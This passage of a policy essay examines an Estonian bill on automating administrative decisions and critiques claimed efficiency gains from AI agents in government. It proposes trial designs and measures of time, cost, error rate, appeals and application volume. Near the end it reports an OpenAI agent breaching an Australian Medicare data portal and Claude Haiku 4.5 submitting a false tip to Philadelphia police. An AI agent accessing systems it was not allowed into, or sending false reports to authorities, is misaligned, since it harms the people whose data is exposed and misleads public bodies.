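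The bill had originally applied the same restriction to "undefined legal concepts", terms such as "good reason" whose meaning an office has to work out in each case. Illimar Pärnamägi of the justice ministry argued that this was too restrictive and would block automation even where it was possible. The committee agreed by six votes to none, with one abstention. It then voted six to one against a proposal from the Isamaa party to ban automation for both discretion and undefined concepts.

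This change matters more for AI agents than for older software because a language model will readily interpret a vague term such as "good reason", which an expert system can do little with. In 2020 Pilving and Mikiver called it "naïve and dangerous" to believe that a kratt could soon comprehend legal texts. Language models have since become far better at reading such texts, but they can still produce a fluent but wrong interpretation. It is also hard to separate interpreting a vague term from exercising discretion, so an authority could be tempted to describe a difficult choice as interpretation.

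The bill has two other safeguards. People affected by an automated procedure would have the right to personal contact with an official and to a hearing, and the authority would have to inform them of these rights. At the urging of the Supreme Court's administrative law chamber, the committee also required an electronic stamp on automated decisions, except where the law lets the authority announce them informally. The stamp shows which institution issued a document and when, and helps reveal later changes. The ministry would have preferred not to change the text, because many decisions now start as database entries and become documents only when somebody downloads them.

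In *Arvamus Haldusmenetluse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnoule*, sent in February 2026, law scholars at the University of Tartu objected that the explanatory memorandum to an earlier draft paid too little attention to the effects on fundamental rights. The right to a hearing partly addresses that concern, but it helps a claimant only if the official she reaches has the authority to change the result.

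The committee proposed a second reading on 10 June and a final vote on 17 June 2026. Its minutes predate both, so they show what the committee wanted but not what became law. Austria's National Council took a similar course on 23 September 2026, when it voted for rules on fully automated decisions and on benefits that the state pays without an application (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026).

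### Ilves's design under these rules

Much of the May paper's design would fit Estonian law. Estonian courts already hold an authority responsible for its software, even when someone else built it. In a 2023 case about school places, described by Nyman-Metcalf, the Tallinn Administrative Court held that whoever commissions a system and sets its parameters is responsible for them. This gives the paper's third safeguard a firm legal basis and means an agency could not blame a supplier paid per permit. Sending exceptions to officials is also consistent with the Päraküla rule, provided the agent can recognise them.

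Agents that use "nuanced judgment" would need further legal authority. Where the law gives an office discretion, the committee's text would require parliament to authorise automation through a special law for each field. That would be slower than Ilves would like, but legislators would have to consider fields such as felling permits and disability benefits separately before removing the official.

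The bill also partly answers one of the paper's open questions. It would give people access to an official and a hearing, and the committee's discussion mentions no fee. It would not guarantee that a person makes the final decision, so a government could still keep humans on the loop for most cases.

The reform would not cover self-adjusting rules. The committee's text covers administrative acts and measures, such as a permit or a payment, and does not authorise an agent to change the conditions for receiving them. A city that wanted its agent to change pollution limits from week to week would need a different legal basis, and legislators would first have to decide how much of their rule-making they were willing to delegate.

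## Measuring whether AI agents improve government

Legislators need some idea of what the public would gain before they hand more decisions to agents. The gains Ilves describes are mostly in productivity. In the May 2025 paper, Ilves and colleagues promise personalised services at "near-zero marginal cost" and rely on the claim that digitally advanced governments outperform the rest by multiples.

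### What near-zero marginal cost leaves out

Marginal cost is the cost of handling one more case. A service can have a low marginal cost and still be expensive, because somebody has to build, secure and maintain the software however many people use it. The Estonian state spends €300 million a year on IT, according to ERR News' *'Historic' Estonia e-state reform targets efficiency, not cuts*, or nearly €220 per resident. The government plans to reduce its IT agencies from ten to six and cut nearly 10 per cent of jobs, but a ministry official, Lauri Luht, said it would reinvest any savings. If the reform works, Estonians should get better services for the same money.

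The officials who deal with exceptions also cost money. Suppose an agent processes 100,000 claims at 20 cents each and passes 10 per cent of them to officials, who spend an hour on each at €25 an hour. The agent costs €20,000 and the officials cost €250,000, so the average claim costs €2.70. If the agent were free, the average would fall only to €2.50, whereas halving the exceptions would reduce it to €1.45. The saving therefore depends mainly on how many cases still need a person. An agency can reduce that number by improving the agent or by making it less cautious, and both would appear as the same saving in its budget.

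### The cost of paperwork

In the May paper, Ilves and his co-authors offer two statistics as evidence of how much waste there is to remove. They put the cost of compliance and reporting in the European Union at up to 3.5 per cent of GDP and cite a survey in which 94 per cent of UK civil servants reported inefficient processes.

The first figure is now 20 years old and comes from the European Commission's *Measuring administrative costs and reducing administrative burdens in the European Union* (2006). Only four member states had measured these costs at the time, so the Commission relied on an extrapolation from Dutch data, which makes the figure a rough guess for most countries. The estimates range from 1.5 per cent of GDP in Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom to 6.8 per cent in Greece and Hungary. Estonia has no separate estimate because the table groups the Baltic states with Malta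 and Cyprus, also at 6.8 per cent.

It also covers less than the May paper suggests. The Commission counted only the cost of providing information that the law requires, and treated the cost of meeting the rules themselves separately. If a factory installs a filter to meet an emissions limit, the filter is a compliance cost and the report on its emissions is an administrative cost. An agent could write the report, but the factory would still have to pay for the filter. Firms would also bear some of the administrative cost without any law, since they keep many records for their own use.

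Paperwork is still a substantial problem. The European Commission estimated that cutting administrative costs by a quarter could raise GDP by up to 1.5 per cent, and it later commissioned measurements of these costs. According to the European Commission (2009), the measurements covered 42 EU legal acts in 13 areas and all 27 member states. *Overview of the administrative costs in all priority areas* gives provisional totals of €115 billion to €130 billion, with tax and customs making up more than 60 per cent. The totals exclude purely national rules, so they can't be used to confirm or refute the 3.5 per cent figure. They do suggest that most of the paperwork is for tax, and Estonia has already automated much of its tax paperwork.

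The UK survey is weaker evidence. It comes from Appian, which sells software for automating office processes and so benefits when people believe offices are inefficient. Even if 94 per cent of civil servants do see some inefficiency, we can't infer from that how much time they lose or whether an agent would save it.

### Do digital governments outperform by multiples?

This claim comes from Ilves's study "The end of bureaucracy", which compares Germany with Estonia and its Baltic neighbours. It appeared in May 2025 in collaboration with the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is affiliated with Germany's Free Democratic Party. *How Estonia outpaced the rest of Europe at digitalization* (Bathke, 2025) reports that, according to the study, Estonia spends one-sixth as much per head as Germany on collecting taxes.

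Technology is only one possible cause of the sixfold gap. Estonia also has lower wages and a much simpler tax system, with a flat income tax, few deductions and no tax on reinvested profits. Organisation matters too. In a passage quoted in Biometric Update's *Estonia has many digital service delivery lessons for Germany*, Ilves writes that central platforms for identity and data sharing reduce what each agency pays to build a new service. Germany could copy the platforms, but it would also have to change its tax law to get the whole saving.

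A second comparison, with the United States, contains many more multiples. The table shows some of the figures that Ilves, Esse and colleagues (2025) collected in *Government Digitization, Efficiency and Performance in the US and Estonia*.

| Measure | Estonia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete an income tax return | 3–5 minutes | About 13 hours |
| Individual tax returns filed online | 98% | About 94% |
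| Time a typical business spends on taxes each year | About 50 hours | 175 hours |
| Administration as a share of health spending | 1.5% | 20–30% |
| World Bank government effectiveness, 2022 | About 89th percentile | About 88th percentile |
| World Bank regulatory quality | About 90th percentile | About 91st percentile |

An Estonian tax return takes minutes, while an American one takes 13 hours. Estonia's simpler tax law and its reuse of data the state already holds explain the difference better than online filing, which is almost as common in the United States. Agents may therefore save the most time in countries with complicated rules and relatively little in Estonia, which is awkward for Ilves.

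The gap in health administration is even larger in dollars. Based on the factsheet's spending figures, Estonia spends about $48 per person on administration, and the United States spends between $2,900 and $4,400. But one national fund insures about 96 per cent of Estonians, while American hospitals and doctors have to bill many insurers. Software helps Estonia run its system at low cost, but it isn't the reason the system is simple.

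The World Bank figures are the most interesting because Ilves and colleagues write in their introduction that the Bank's governance indicators come closest to a universal definition of good government. The two countries score almost the same on government effectiveness. Such a broad index may miss the hours people save on forms, so this result does not refute the other rows. Most likely, good digital systems make particular transactions many times faster, while the overall quality of government depends on much else. If so, the claim about multiples is well supported for some tasks but not for whole governments.

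Even in Estonia, faster transactions have not always meant less bureaucracy. *Estonia's push for 90% business reporting reduction*, an article by the British organisation WIG, describes how, although every public service was online, entrepreneurs still faced more than 400 reporting requirements from 24 agencies, which often asked for similar data. Digitisation had left the bureaucracy in place and "simply moved it online", which is close to what Ilves calls PDFication.

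### What Ilves's inventory of Estonia shows

These comparisons all concern digital government before AI agents. In 2026, Ilves published an inventory of AI in Estonia on Substack. It mixes systems in use, targets and measured results, which are not equally good evidence.

Estonia has more than 220 AI applications in its public sector, up from the roughly 140 that Ilves counted in his earlier essay. One of them is Bürokratt, a network of virtual assistants for public services, which 18 agencies use. These numbers show that Estonian agencies are willing to adopt AI, but not that it works. A tool that sorts incoming mail counts as much as one that helps decide benefit claims, and many of the 220 may not be agents, because the count covers AI in general. For Bürokratt, a more useful measure would be the percentage of users who get a correct answer and do not have to phone an official afterwards.

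The inventory also includes a target of cutting the time spent handling consultations on draft laws by 25 per cent. Reading all the comments, grouping them and drafting replies is sensible work for a language model. But a ministry can also save time by reading less carefully. A bad summary could reduce Cybernetica's 11 pages of objections to the agent-code bill to one line, and the ministry would then meet its target but miss the problem with authentication. To check for this, officials could read a sample of the comments in full and count the serious objections that the software left out.

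In a survey of staff, 37 per cent said they used AI every day and 67 per cent said it made them more productive, but only 2 per cent thought it could fully replace them. The 67 per cent is encouraging, but people are not very good at estimating how much time a tool saves them, particularly if they enjoy using it. An official who drafts a letter in five minutes may forget the ten minutes spent correcting it. The 2 per cent is hard to interpret because few people like to call themselves replaceable. Still, these employees know their work better than a consultant does, and their answers are consistent with agents taking over tasks more easily than whole jobs.

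### The freed doctor's appointments

The inventory's best measured result comes from healthcare: about 100,590 freed doctor's appointments and savings of €900,000 a year. If both figures cover the same period, the saving is about €9 per appointment:

€900,000 ÷ 100,590 ≈ €8.95

A saving of about €9 per appointment is modest and believable. If an appointment takes 15 minutes, that values the time at about €36 an hour. But readers can't judge the saving without knowing what period the figures cover, because if the appointments built up over two years and the €900,000 is for one, the saving doubles to about €18 each.

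The total is also small, at 0.3 per cent of the €300 million that the state spends on IT each year. But money may be the wrong measure here. At 15 minutes each, the appointments add up to about 25,000 hours, which doctors presumably used to see other patients. People waiting for an appointment would get one sooner even though the health budget would not shrink, so an agency that reported only euros would understate what it had achieved.

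This saving came from data consent rather than agents, which is a problem for Ilves's argument. Data consent lets people agree to share information the state already holds about them. Estonia has been building this kind of ordinary digital government for 20 years, and the saving supports his older argument that good data infrastructure is worthwhile. A minister can't learn from it what an agent would add. A fair test would compare an agent with a low-cost improvement like data consent, as well as with the old paper process.

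### What can go wrong in use

A benefit office can meet the May paper's standard of 97 per cent accuracy and still make far more errors in one group's claims than in others. If nine in ten claimants have ordinary records and the agent decides 98 per cent of their claims correctly, it can get 12 per cent of the remaining claims wrong and still reach 97 per cent overall. The smaller group, which might consist of recent immigrants with foreign documents, would then face six times the error rate of everyone else. Ilves and his co-authors hope that agents can detect and correct unfair patterns as they work. But an agent can only correct a pattern that somebody measures, and to measure it the office has to know which claimants belong to which group, which may require sensitive data.

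Agents working for the public could also flood an office with applications. An agent needs almost no time to fill in a form that takes a person two hours, so people may apply for anything they have even a small chance of getting. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a week and its software settles 80 per cent of them, leaving 200 for officials. If applications rise fivefold, officials are back to handling 1,000 a week, and the agency saves no labour. A smaller rise would cancel the savings if the extra applications were unusually complicated or badly prepared.

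Appeals could grow even faster. Today many people accept a refusal because challenging it is tiring. An agent can draft an appeal against every refusal, and if the share of people who appeal rises from 5 to 50 per cent, an office that refuses 1,000 claims has to deal with 500 appeals instead of 50. Some of those appeals will correct real errors. But hearings take up officials' time, and Estonian legislators want to keep hearings human.

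An increase in applications is sometimes desirable. Ilves and colleagues estimate that about five million American households do not claim a tax credit for low earners each year, leaving more than $7 billion unpaid. If agents helped those households claim the credit, the rise in applications would be what the law intended. For fixed entitlements, the state can also avoid a surge in applications by paying people without requiring them to apply. Estonia began offering family benefits proactively, and all new parents there now receive them.

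Agents that a government did not deploy can also cause trouble on its systems. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam, and the police objected that it took two months to detect and report the incident, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

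Both incidents did little damage, but the delays are worrying because an authority cannot include the harm an agent does in its results if it does not know the agent has been in its systems. The Government of Estonia's proposed agent codes would not reveal agents that arrive without a code.

### What an agency should measure before and after

Ilves and his co-authors acknowledge that many AI projects, as governments and companies run them today, "are bound to fail". They also mention Klarna, a payments company that put AI first and then went back to hiring people. A public agency would find it harder to go back if its experienced caseworkers had already left, so it should collect evidence before reducing staff.

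The safest start is a trial in which the agent drafts decisions that nobody sends out, while officials decide the same cases as usual. Experienced officials then compare the two sets without knowing which is which. Once the agent is good enough to use, the agency can assign routine cases at random to the agent or to officials for a few months. Comparing this year with last year is less reliable, because a new law or a recession can change the cases that come in. The trial needs about 1,500 cases in each group to distinguish an error rate of 3 per cent from one of 5 per cent.

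The agency should measure **time** from the moment a person starts looking for help until the decision takes effect. In Estonia's online divorce service, for example, Bathke reports that an applicant can be ready to submit the form in 45 seconds, but both spouses must still meet an official before the marriage ends. The agency should also report how long the slowest tenth of cases take, since an agent can lower the average while unusual cases take longer than before.

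**Cost** should include the software, the officials who supervise it, the handling of appeals, the correction of mistakes and the applicant's time. If applicants' time is left out, an office that saves ten minutes by making each claimant spend an hour correcting a form will look more efficient.

To measure the **error rate**, the agency needs the officials' error rate from before the change as a baseline. It also needs separate figures for wrongful refusals and undeserved awards, and for each of the main groups of claimants. The reviewers should judge cases against the law, because checking them against the agent's instructions would miss a mistake like the one in the Päraküla permits.

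Appeals are harder to interpret once agents can write them. A rise may mean decisions have got worse or only that appealing has become easier. The share of appeals that succeed helps separate the two, though more hopeless appeals can lower that share even when the number of real errors stays the same. The agency should therefore publish both the number of appeals and the number that succeed.

The **volume of applications** also needs a baseline, ideally from before personal agents become common. Officials should count people separately from applications, to distinguish ten new claimants from one claimant whose agent has applied ten times. They should also record how many new claimants were entitled to what they asked for. If most were, the agency may need a larger budget even though its agent works well.
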